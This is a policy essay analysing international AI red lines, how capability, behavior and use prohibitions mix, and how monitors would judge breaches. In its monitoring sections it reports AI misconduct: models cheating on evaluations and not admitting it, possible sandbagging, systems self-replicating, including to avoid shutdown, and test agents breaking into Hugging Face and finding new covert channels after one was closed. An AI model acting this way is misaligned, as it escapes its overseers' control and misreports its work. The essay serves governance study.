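Suppose a red line forbids any AI system that can attack a power grid. In January, a developer finishes training a model that has learned enough to take over a grid's controls, but nobody knows this. In March, testers try to make it do so and fail. In April, the developer releases the model in a product with filters and refusal training. In June, a second team removes the refusal training from its own copy, gives it better tools, and gets it to bring down a replica grid. Nobody ever gets the released product to attack anything.

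| Meaning of "able" | Verdict | Wording that suggests this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model could do it | In breach since January | "Technically capable", in the OECD post |
| Testers can draw it out | In breach since June | Models that "exhibit the capability", in The Future Society's line on hidden messages |
| The released product will do it | Not in breach | Publicly deployed systems "must not be able to generate" abuse images, in The Future Society's line on children |

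If the line restricts deployment, the verdicts also differ on the April release. If the underlying ability counts, the developer unknowingly released a forbidden system. If only a demonstrated ability counts, the release complied at the time, and the model would still comply today if the June team had given up early. If the line concerns the released product, the developer has done nothing wrong so far, but a jailbreak published in August could put the product in breach until the developer blocked it, even though the model hadn't changed.

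The lists seldom specify which meaning applies. The campaign's persuasion example covers capabilities that "demonstrably exceed" those of human experts, which suggests a test, but its self-replication example uses only "capable".

When "able" refers to the released product, a capability prohibition is close to a behavior prohibition. To show that a product is unable to attack a power grid in this sense, the developer has to show that it won't do so whatever anyone types. This may be another reason why lists place rules about ability under behaviors.

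### Four examples with a credited source

The FAQ credits an earlier text or agreement for four of its ten examples.

| Example | Source | Kind in the source | Kind in the FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | UNESCO Recommendation | Use | Use |
| Nuclear command and control | US–China statement | Use | Use |
| Autonomous self-replication | Beijing statement | Capability | Capability |
| Termination principle | Universal Guidelines for AI | Duty to shut a system down | Capability, in a loose sense |

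The campaign kept the source's kind of prohibition in three of the four examples for which the FAQ credits a source. Because the sources differ from one another, copying them faithfully would still have produced a mixed list. But all four items that mix kinds of prohibition are among the six examples with no credited source, so faithful copying explains the variety across the list but not the mixture within single items.

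The surveillance example stays close to UNESCO's statement that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance. The OECD post instead describes the Recommendation as a call to prohibit "social scoring and mass surveillance systems". A city that tracks all its residents with ordinary traffic software clearly goes against UNESCO's wording, but it could argue that the post's version doesn't cover software made for counting cars.

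The US–China statement concerns the *decision to use* nuclear weapons, but the FAQ gives three versions of it. The first is the campaign's broader example on nuclear command. The second reports an agreement that AI "should never make decisions" over the use of nuclear weapons, which sounds like a rule on a system's behavior. The third reports that the two countries agreed "humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons". A system that decided where to store warheads might breach the third version even if nobody had let it decide whether to use them.

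The self-replication example keeps the Beijing statement's focus on ability but requires only authorization, whereas IDAIS required both approval and assistance. Another answer in the FAQ describes the Beijing line as restricting systems that can replicate "without human oversight", which is weaker still, because an engineer who watches an agent copy itself and says nothing has arguably overseen the copying without authorizing it.

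Other authors turned the same line into a behavior prohibition. The World Economic Forum article, which mentions the Beijing statement as a similar concept, forbids systems to "autonomously create copies of themselves". The OECD post describes self-replication as a system "copying or improving itself" without approval. According to the post, this is easier to define than power seeking because it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes".

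This suggests that the item got its wrong heading because the campaign took the line from scientists who had written about abilities and placed it under a heading that the World Economic Forum article had used for acts. The campaign hasn't described doing this, so it's an inference, but it would explain the mismatch without anyone having misunderstood the hazard.

### How a duty to shut down became a ban on building

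Termination is the only one of the four examples that changed kind. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) divides its twelve provisions into two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. One of the obligations requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it if human control is "no longer possible". The civil-society drafters wrote prohibitions where they wanted them, such as one against national governments keeping general-purpose scores on their citizens.

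This duty falls on whoever has set up a system and arises when control fails. The Public Voice wrote in its explanatory memorandum that it chose the word "institution" to underscore the "permanent, ongoing nature" of the obligations. The campaign replaced the duty with a ban on developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" once people lose meaningful control. The ban falls on developers and applies before anything has gone wrong.

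The change makes sense because nobody can fulfill a duty to shut down a system that can't be shut down, and a ban on building such systems makes the duty possible to fulfill. The ban also helps with a problem in the 2018 text. Shutting a system down is a way of controlling it, so if human control is strictly impossible, termination is impossible too. An early draft on the website of EPIC, an American privacy group, avoided this problem by requiring termination if the institution "will lose control", which meant acting while it still could. The campaign's version instead requires that people can still switch off a system they can no longer direct.

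The FAQ also misstates the original duty. It says that institutions must shut a system down if meaningful human control "can no longer be ensured", whereas the 2018 text requires this only if control is impossible. Suppose a bank's monitoring of a trading agent fails for an hour. The bank can't ensure control during that hour but could still regain it, so it would have to shut the agent down under the FAQ's description, but not yet under the 2018 text.

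### Signs of copying in the mixed items

Part of the FAQ's example on weapons of mass destruction looks copied from the Beijing weapons item, although the FAQ cites no source for the example. Both texts contain the same odd reference to violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and scholars who compare manuscripts treat a shared mistake as evidence of copying.

The garbled sentence in the example on children, which prohibits "the use of AI systems from generating" abuse material, may have a similar explanation. Without "the use of", the sentence is grammatical and becomes a behavior prohibition. The Future Society's report, published before the campaign added this example, recommended prohibiting *systems* that "facilitate hidden or manipulative interactions", and the FAQ repeats that phrase almost exactly. Perhaps someone first wrote a sentence about systems and then inserted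 "the use of" to fit it under the heading of uses. This is a guess, but it explains the grammar better than deliberate ambiguity does.

The campaign's expanded cyber example resembles a passage in the same report about systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws "at a speed and scale that outpaces defensive capabilities". The FAQ's version refers to exploitation that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". The report's passage describes a *risk*, though, and the red lines come afterward. A risk description can combine abilities, acts and uses because nobody has to comply with it. If the campaign drew on this passage, it made a description part of a prohibition without deciding whether the prohibition covered abilities, acts or uses.

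### Real borderline cases and wrong headings

Better drafting wouldn't remove all of the overlap between categories, because some of it is in the subject itself. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the refusal is a behavior of the system, but it also limits what the user can obtain. To the user, a product that always refuses is much the same as one that lacks the information. The two differ in practice only when someone gets past the safeguards, for instance by obtaining the model's weights and removing its refusal training. This partly excuses the OECD post's treatment of "refuse" and "unable" as closely related.

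An event can also belong to two categories, as when an operator orders an attack and the system carries it out. Sometimes a system's act can't be identified without knowing about the user. The World Economic Forum article concedes that its line on weapons advice is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. For example, a paragraph about solvents could be useless to a novice but give a trained chemist the only information they lacked.

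The campaign's headings for self-replication and termination are a different case, because neither subject is hard to classify. Moving both examples to a new heading for capabilities would fix the problem without rewording either rule. The impersonation example could move from uses to behaviors in the same way.

A new heading isn't enough to fix the four mixed items. The persuasion example requires both an ability and a use, so it doesn't fit under any single heading. Someone has to decide what the cyber example and the one on children forbid. The weapons example is the only one where much of the difficulty comes from the subject, and even there the drafters could have specified whether a system must actually have helped someone.

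Segerie has written that the exact wording of red lines is "pretty finicky and must emerge from a dedicated negotiation". That is a fair defense of items whose meaning governments still have to settle, but the campaign could correct the three wrong headings without negotiation.

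## Whether the mixture is a deliberate layered design

A mixed list could also be intentional. Fire law restricts flammable building materials, requires alarms and punishes arsonists, and each rule helps when another fails. If the drafters intended the AI lists to work in a similar way, the mixture would be a strength rather than a sign of confusion.

### The case for layers

For a cyberattack on a power grid, a capability prohibition would apply first, because testers can look for the ability before a developer releases the model. If they miss it, a behavior prohibition still requires the developer to design the system not to break into grids and the company running it to watch for attempts. If someone gets the system to attack a grid anyway, a use prohibition lets a court punish that person.

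Layers add more protection when they fail for different reasons. Suppose tests miss one dangerous model in five, and monitoring misses one attack in five. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous model gets past both one time in 25. If every model that can fool the testers can also fool the monitors, the rate is still one in five.

Advocates of red lines have written that different kinds of red lines need different enforcement. According to the World Economic Forum article, governments would typically enforce red lines on uses through penalties after a violation. For red lines on behaviors, they might combine penalties with design requirements that apply beforehand, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent. The OECD blog post, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, argues that fines and even criminal penalties can't deter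 behaviors that lead to an irreversible loss of human control. But both texts divide red lines only into uses and behaviors, so neither describes a separate layer for capabilities.

The World Economic Forum article also recommends that developers add safeguards in case the argument that a system is safe turns out to be wrong, along with continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown. It compares this approach to aviation and nuclear energy. These measures are several ways of enforcing a single red line. A list of only behavior prohibitions could have all of them, so they don't explain why a list would contain several kinds of prohibition.

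The Future Society's report on the London discussion comes closer to describing a layered design. Participants noted that no safeguard against jailbreaks is fully reliable, and they discussed a red line that would deny advanced models direct access to critical infrastructure. A model could then recommend an action but not execute it without a human. This rule about what people may connect to a model would make up for unreliable limits on the model's behavior. Participants also recognized that access rules can fail, because a capable model might persuade a person to act on its behalf. The report separately recommends "capability-based stop-gaps", levels of ability that would automatically trigger tighter restrictions, but does not define them.

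### Four signs of deliberate layering

A list can contain every kind of prohibition without any of them supporting the others. Four features would suggest that the drafters planned the layers:

1. The list covers the same hazard at more than one level.
2. It names who has to comply at each level.
3. It has a rule for which level governs when two conflict.
4. It gives a reason for leaving a level out.

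The first sign matters most, because a rule about surveillance gives no protection if a rule about self-replication fails. The fourth is useful because it shows that the drafters considered a level they didn't use.

| Sign | Beijing statement | Global Call's examples | OECD blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hazard at several levels | Partly | Partly | Yes, for surveillance and impersonation |
| Duty-bearer for each level | Partly: developers, for every item | No | Yes |
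| Rule for conflicts | No | No | No |
| Reason for leaving a level out | No | No | No |

The Beijing statement mostly gives each hazard a single item. Replication and power seeking overlap somewhat, since an agent that copies itself onto other people's servers might cross both lines. The best evidence of layering is the deception item, which protects the tests for the other four. It suggests the drafters had thought about how one rule depends on another.

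IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers for the whole list, and its later Venice statement adds that they must satisfy domestic authorities. This identifies who bears the duty, but developers bear it for both capability and behavior red lines. IDAIS also calls its list non-exhaustive, which might explain why a particular hazard is missing but not why the list has no use prohibitions.

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines' list, the example about children is the most clearly layered, because its monitoring after deployment can catch harms that the earlier assessment missed. The cyber example also covers several levels, but it doesn't assign responsibility for each level.

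The persuasion example is evidence against a layered design, because a breach requires both superhuman ability and use for mass manipulation. In a layered design, either one alone would be a breach.

The FAQ describes enforcement at several levels of government: an international treaty, national governments, and a technical body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But it doesn't match these levels to kinds of prohibition or describe how rules on uses and behaviors would work together.

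The OECD blog post is the most layered of the three. It explains that red lines on uses limit deployers and users, while red lines on behaviors apply to system design, and it covers surveillance and impersonation under both. It has no rule for resolving conflicts between red lines, though its two on surveillance need one. It also lists child sexual abuse material only under uses and help with biological weapons only under behaviors, without giving a reason.

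These scores don't rule out a private plan to layer the prohibitions, since short public statements often omit such detail. But the texts give little reason to think that layering produced the mixture in the campaign's list, and only somewhat more reason to think so for the Beijing statement.

### The EU AI Act's two sets of rules

The EU AI Act separates different kinds of rules. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, most of them uses, while another chapter sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Act doesn't ban the most capable models, but it requires their providers to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), but the provider can contest this.

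Manipulation falls under both sets of rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes harmful manipulation among the risks that providers should assess. If a provider misses this risk and another company uses the model in a gambling app that manipulates players into serious losses, Article 5 of the AI Act can still apply to the app. Both rules can apply because the two companies have separate duties.

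The coverage is less complete for cyberattacks. Under the code, providers should assess the risk, but Article 5 doesn't ban using AI to attack a power grid. This is probably because hacking is already a crime, so other laws provide the missing layer. An international list can rely on other laws in this way only if all the countries involved have them.

The EU regulates models separately from what people do with them, which is the most layered part of its approach. The OECD post overlooks this separation when it describes the Act and the code together as red lines on uses.

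### A banned goal with a limit on computing

A draft treaty from November 2025 has a much more deliberate structure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that such systems could cause human extinction.

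Article I forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to seek to do so. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is a capability prohibition, but nobody could safely run a full test of whether a system meets the definition. It would also be hard to prove that a laboratory was seeking to build such a system, since the laboratory could say it was trying to build a better chatbot.

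The draft deals with this by setting limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, training needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, training needs no approval.

The draft prohibits further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the agreement. Anyone who breaks the limits without authorization is presumed to have been trying to create superintelligence, so an inspector only has to establish how much computation took place, not what the laboratory intended.

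Laboratories could evade the limits on training by hiding their computers, so the draft requires states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities. Running at half their peak speed on low-precision calculations, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a group small enough to escape the rule would be slow.

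Better algorithms could also undermine the training limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴. The draft therefore also restricts research on such algorithms to keep the training limits effective, much as the Beijing item on deception helps keep test results meaningful.

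The draft shows all four signs, although its rule for conflicts is incomplete. It addresses one hazard through a banned goal, limits on training, and rules on chips and research. It places the duties on states, which must also control the companies in their territory. The assumption about aims connects the training limits to the banned goal. A technical body can authorize exceptions, but either the United States or China can veto them.

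Scher and colleagues also explain what they left out. They would have preferred to limit training based on the resulting system's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They considered it infeasible to stop people from using existing models with public weights, so they restricted large modifications to those models instead.

Yet the draft hardly mixes prohibitions the way the international lists do. Nearly all of its rules support a single capability prohibition, and it has no general prohibition on what systems do or what people use them for. A list can therefore be layered without mixing capability, behavior and use prohibitions, and the campaign's list mixes all three with very little layering.

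The approach can also cover companies that aren't trying to build superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a company repeated that training without permission, the draft would treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the company only wanted a model for translating documents.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts from a similar limit on computing and asks when states should relax it. Finke also considers banning abilities directly, such as autonomous self-replication or cyberattacks at a certain level. Such a ban would target the danger itself, so states might never need to relax it. But nobody has yet specified levels of ability in a way that is hard to get around, and states may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

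Finke therefore prefers a computing limit that states can verify, and would leave the harder question for later. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. In this model, the kinds of rule apply in sequence, and a more accurate judgment about when development is safe eventually replaces the crude limit.

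### A layered draft for the grid attack

None of these models combines all three kinds of prohibition for a single hazard. For the attack on a power grid, a short draft could do so as follows:

1. No developer may release a model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid with its safeguards removed, except to defenders approved by a regulator.
2. No AI system may break into a grid's control systems without the grid company's permission, whether or not anyone asked it to.
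3. No one may use an AI system to attack a power grid or to prepare such an attack.

| | Clause 1: capability | Clause 2: behavior | Clause 3: use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model brings down a replica grid in an agreed test | A system enters a real grid's controls without permission | A person uses a system to attack a grid or prepare an attack |
| Duty-bearer | The developer | The company running the system | Everyone |
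| Evidence | Results from an independent laboratory | Activity logs from the system and the grid | Instructions, account records and evidence of intent |
| Consequence | Release only to approved defenders | Shutdown, and no restart until a regulator agrees | Criminal prosecution |

The draft also needs a rule that complying with one clause is no defense for breaking another. A company with approval to use a dangerous model would then still be responsible if the model broke into a grid. The grid company's written permission would exempt a test from clauses 2 and 3, but a model that succeeded in the test would still fall under clause 1. The draft has no clause against causing a blackout because such a clause would cover ordinary software errors, which electricity safety rules can handle.

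Suppose a model hides its ability during the tests, and its developer releases it. Clause 1 has failed, but if the model later breaks into a grid's controls while doing maintenance work, the logs can show this before it cuts the power. This is why clause 2 applies at the break-in and doesn't require a blackout. If a saboteur uses an ordinary chatbot to write deceptive emails to grid engineers, only clause 3 applies.

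The layers offer less protection if someone steals a model's weights. The thief won't ask a regulator for approval or keep logs for inspectors, so clauses 1 and 2 do little to stop an attack. Clause 3 still applies, but a court may not be able to use it until the attack has already caused a blackout, and only if someone can find the thief.

### Defensive work and disputes

A layered list can also forbid useful work. Suppose a university group builds a model that finds flaws in grid software and wants to publish it so that small electricity companies can protect themselves. If the model can also exploit the flaws, clause 1 forbids publishing it. A list with only a use prohibition would allow it.

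Careful drafting can reduce the amount of useful work that a capability prohibition blocks. Clause 1 restricts release but not development, so the group may build the model and give it to approved companies. Scher and colleagues' draft likewise lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations and medical technology. But small companies may struggle to get approval, and participants in the London discussion warned that national carve-outs could weaken international rules. They also expected governments and companies to cite national security to justify only superficial human oversight. Any capability prohibition strict enough to be effective will probably still block some useful work.

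Another objection is that three clauses give people three sets of definitions to argue about. If an agent breaks into a power grid after an ambiguous instruction, the company that deployed the agent and its customer may blame each other, and both may blame the developer. The World Economic Forum article calls for developers, deployers and end users to share responsibility. Unless a rule divides that responsibility, each can claim that someone else should have prevented the attack.

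Stating who must follow each clause helps, because the company can't escape clause 2 by showing that its customer breached clause 3. A list with a single kind of prohibition would also lead to disputes. If the only rule banned *using* AI to attack a grid, lawyers would argue about whether a company that carelessly deployed an unsafe agent had "used" it for an attack. A single-kind list is simpler to read, but it leaves gaps, such as the agent that attacks without being asked or the saboteur who uses a chatbot.

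Whether the extra protection justifies the extra rules depends on the hazard. If a chatbot defames someone, a court can order a correction and damages, so penalties may be enough. Penalties are much less useful against an attack that nobody can reverse. This difference is a good reason to layer rules for some hazards and use a single rule for others, but drafters who do this should explain which hazards need more than one.

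### Organizing a list into layers afterward

A mixed list can look like a layered system even if its drafters didn't mean the rules to support one another. Anyone can assign its capability prohibitions to testers, its behavior prohibitions to monitors and its use prohibitions to courts. This would also work on a list put together at random, because it only requires the list to contain several kinds of rule.

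A better test is to delete an item and see whether the rest of the list still covers the hazard. If the campaign deleted its example on mass surveillance, nothing else on the list would forbid mass surveillance. The same is true of nuclear command. Deleting self-replication would leave a smaller gap, because the termination example would still cover a system designed to spread so widely that nobody could stop it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, deleting the training limits would leave in place the ban on the goal itself and the restrictions on chips and research.

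Still, negotiators could turn an unplanned mixture into a layered treaty. Finke points to the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose parties were too unsure how to protect the ozone layer to commit to specific measures, so they committed to research first. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then phased out ozone-depleting substances. The campaign likewise leaves its definitions for later, and says any treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it.

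Some of the layers already exist in separate documents. The Future Society has a capability rule on nuclear launch, and the campaign has a use rule. In a treaty that included both, the capability rule would cover an air force that connected an AI system to its launch controls but kept launch authority with its generals. The use rule would cover one that let an AI system decide when to launch but had an officer press the button. However, neither document presents its rule as a backup for the other.

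## How the mixture complicates monitoring and judging a breach

Enforcing a red line requires a monitor to gather evidence of compliance and an adjudicator to decide whether that evidence shows a breach. A mixed list complicates the monitor's work first, because capability, behavior and use prohibitions require different evidence, and the monitor has to choose what to record before anyone has ruled on what an item means.

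### What a monitor has to observe

Monitoring a capability prohibition requires test results, preferably from before release and from a copy of the model without its safeguards. Monitoring a behavior prohibition requires records of what the system did, such as the commands an agent ran and the servers it contacted. Monitoring a use prohibition requires evidence of what people asked a system to do, whose accounts they used, and what they wanted the result for.

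Evidence of what a model can do is a poor substitute for evidence of how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each and looked for cheating, defined as breaking a task's rules or going outside its limits to reach the goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, and the more capable models didn't cheat more often. A monitor with only capability scores couldn't have told which models would break the rules most.

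Asking the models what they had done wouldn't have helped much. They said what they had done and acknowledged it was wrong less than half the time, and some had written almost no reasoning about the step in question. Monitoring behavior therefore requires a record of actions that the system can't edit.

Test results can also be inaccurate, because a model scores too high if it looks up the answers online and too low if it fails on purpose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs of deliberate failure. The search found no model reasoning about failing on purpose. But some models could fail deliberately when told to, and the search might have missed a model that didn't write down its intention.

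A monitor outside the companies has less evidence to work with. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, predicts that early power seeking will leave obvious traces. A more capable agent might leave fewer traces and make its activity look legitimate. A monitor that relied on public traces would then be least likely to detect power seeking by the most capable systems, so it would need the companies' own logs.

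Even perfect knowledge of an AI system may not show whether someone has breached a use prohibition. To check for mass surveillance, for example, a monitor would have to find out which cameras a city had connected, whom the city was tracking and who had ordered the tracking. Testing the camera software would reveal little of this.

Mixed items make it easy to collect the wrong evidence. Suppose a monitor takes the Global Call's example on weapons of mass destruction to be a capability prohibition and spends its whole budget on tests. A year later, the adjudicator rules that the line forbids only help that a system has actually given. The monitor now has scores for forty models but no record of what any of them told a user. (Many national rules leave even more open, since more than half of those that Schwab and colleagues counted don't specify who would detect a breach.)

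### Self-replication in a laboratory

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested one openly available model from Meta and one from Alibaba. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to "replicate yourself", and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the system was running at the end. In ten trials each, the system with Meta's model succeeded five times and the one with Alibaba's nine times. Neither system refused in any trial. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake.

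Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely, because five successes could reflect a true rate from about 20 to 80 percent. This matters little for a capability prohibition, because a single genuine success shows the ability. The bigger weakness is how easy the task was. The systems began with access to their own files, on a machine powerful enough to run a second copy, and nobody tried to stop them. Outside the laboratory, a system would also have to obtain a machine and keep its copy running while people tried to remove it.

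The team's follow-up on more models, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. It also described cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found out that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to.

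AISI separately tests the skills that replication would require. On eleven such tasks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. They did best on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

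These figures predate the models of 2026. In May of that year, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by the safety group Palisade Research, showed that some newer models could break into other computers on a test network and copy themselves there when told to. The researchers had put weaknesses in the network for the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also noted that malware has copied itself for decades, and that a company would probably notice files as large as a model's weights crossing its network.

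### Whether a successful test breaches "able to"

The Beijing statement forbids systems "able to copy or improve" themselves, but it doesn't specify under what conditions. If doing so on a prepared machine with no opposition is enough, the Fudan systems had crossed the red line in 2024. If a system has to manage it on the open internet, AISI's results suggest that the models of mid-2025 had not yet crossed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the abilities involved in loss of control generally. Researchers had seen rudimentary forms of these abilities in laboratories, but systems in ordinary deployment did not show them consistently.

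Elsewhere in the Beijing statement, the IDAIS signatories wanted scientists to develop tests for the lines before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed", so in March 2024 they presumably thought the lines were still some way off. That fits badly with a reading under which Meta's model, released that July, had already crossed one. But the signatories may have underestimated how fast the field was moving.

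The outcome of a case could also depend on who bears the burden of proof. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", the lowest grade on its scale, because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. With evidence like that, neither an accuser nor a developer could prove whether a system can replicate in the real world. The Beijing statement puts the burden on developers, so an adjudicator applying it could find that a developer had failed to demonstrate compliance even though nobody had shown that the system breached the red line.

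### Whether an instruction counts as approval

The Beijing item makes an exception for copying with "explicit human approval and assistance". An order to replicate is explicit approval, so the order given in the Fudan trials excuses the copying. It doesn't excuse the ability to copy, because approval doesn't change what a system can do.

It makes sense to count only help with the copying itself as assistance. Someone defending the systems could argue that the researchers also assisted by preparing the machine, but people have to build and switch on every AI system. If that counted as assistance, no system could replicate unassisted and the item would forbid nothing. Under the narrower reading, the trials involved approval without assistance, so they don't meet the Beijing exception, which requires both. They would meet the exception in the Global Call's example, which requires only authorization.

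Neither text specifies whose approval counts. In another of the Fudan scenarios, a "bad actor" adds code that orders the system to replicate whenever someone tries to shut it down. A human has then literally authorized the copying, although he should have no right to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* applies its results to two threats: people who deliberately release self-replicating agents, and agents that replicate on their own initiative. A capability prohibition covers both because both depend on the same ability. A behavior prohibition that allows any copying a human has approved covers only the second. To cover deliberate release too, it would have to name the people entitled to give approval, such as the developer or the owner of the machine.

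It is harder to judge whether someone approved an agent's action when they approved only the goal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which an agent has to keep a service running smoothly and might copy itself to do this. In one version, an automated process keeps cutting the service back. The person who assigned the job wanted the service to stay up but may never have thought about copies, so their approval of the copying was hardly explicit. But ordinary cloud software starts extra copies of a program when demand rises, and few people would want to forbid that. An operator could avoid the dispute by authorizing, say, up to five copies on named machines.

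| What happened | If the ability is forbidden | If only unauthorized copying is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A system copies itself after researchers tell it to | Breach, if success on a prepared machine is enough | No breach |
| A system copies itself during an unrelated task | Breach, on the same condition | Breach |
| An agent copies itself to keep a service running | Breach, on the same condition | Depends on whether the task implied permission |
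| A criminal orders his agent to spread | Breach, if the agent is able to | No breach, unless approval must come from someone entitled to give it |

### A model released with safeguards against weapons work

AI companies increasingly acknowledge that their models might help people make biological weapons. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Anthropic rated its newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium in 2025, and OpenAI rated its own as high. A company that acknowledges this risk can still release a model if it considers its safeguards good enough.

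Suppose a developer's tests show that its model, without safeguards, would substantially help a novice design a biological weapon. The developer adds refusal training and filters, then releases the model. For a month, nobody gets dangerous help from it. In the second month, a user gets past the filters, and the model gives them substantial help.

To check for a forbidden ability, a monitor would compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, and would have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. To check for forbidden help, it would look through records of conversations. The release looks different under each reading of the two texts:

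| Reading | First month: safeguards hold | Second month: a user gets real help |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: the model could help, ignoring safeguards | Breach since training | Still in breach |
| Beijing: the released product could help | No breach, unless a possible jailbreak counts | Breach |
| Beijing: the model has helped | No breach | Breach |
| Global Call: deploying a model that could help, ignoring safeguards | Breach since release | Still in breach |
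| Global Call: deploying a model that has helped | No breach | Breach, possibly dating back to release |

In the last row, the Global Call's example restricts deployment, but the fact that makes the deployment unlawful occurs a month after release. An adjudicator could treat the release as a breach in retrospect, which would punish the developer for something it couldn't have known for certain at the time. The adjudicator could instead treat every day the model stays online as a new act of deployment. The developer would then be in breach from the day the model gave the help, and could end the breach by withdrawing the model.

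### How much help is substantial

A breach of the Beijing item requires a substantial increase in people's ability. AISI has measured something close to this by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for a virology procedure, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

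The size of that effect depends on how many people would have succeeded without a model. If one person in five succeeds with the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that to just over half with a model. If one in fifty succeeds with the internet alone, the same multiplier raises that to about one in eleven. An adjudicator might call the first increase substantial and hesitate over the second. Even a large increase doesn't settle whether a model helps people *design* a weapon, because a feasible written protocol is not a weapon.

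The choice of baseline matters just as much. If last year's freely available models already give a novice most of the help a new model does, the new model adds little compared with them but a lot compared with the internet. If existing models are the baseline, each release could add only a little, and the industry could end up far past the line without any one developer crossing it. If the internet is the baseline, the first developer to cross the line would be in breach, but so would everyone who later released a similar model, even if withdrawing theirs would barely change what a novice could do.

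Safeguards make a breach even harder to judge. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. If a successful jailbreak by an expert is enough to make a product "able" to help (one of the three senses the word can have), no safeguarded model passes. But the effort required varied widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. A rule could instead require safeguards to withstand a set amount of effort, such as a hundred hours of attack by specialists. Models with public weights would usually fail this test, because anyone can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off their filters.

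Some safeguards also depend on what other companies' systems can do. Developers of specialized biological tools sometimes withhold technical details to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether general coding agents can recreate such tools from public information. If they can, outsiders who couldn't rebuild a tool in January might be able to by June, even though its developer has changed nothing. Under a red line defined by what the tool enables, it's unclear whether the tool's developer, the maker of the coding agent or neither would be in breach.

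### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal database, and that they found another way to communicate after researchers closed off that channel. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

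A monitor would need logs from both companies to establish what the agents did. It would also need the testers' instructions and their plans for containing the agents to tell which actions the testers had permitted.

The incident is stronger evidence of a forbidden capability than most tests, since the target was real and had its own defenses. The Beijing item on cyberattacks covers systems able to cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", so an adjudicator would have to decide whether agents that can get into such a company could also do that much damage. If they could, they crossed the red line when they acquired the ability, and the July break-in only revealed it.

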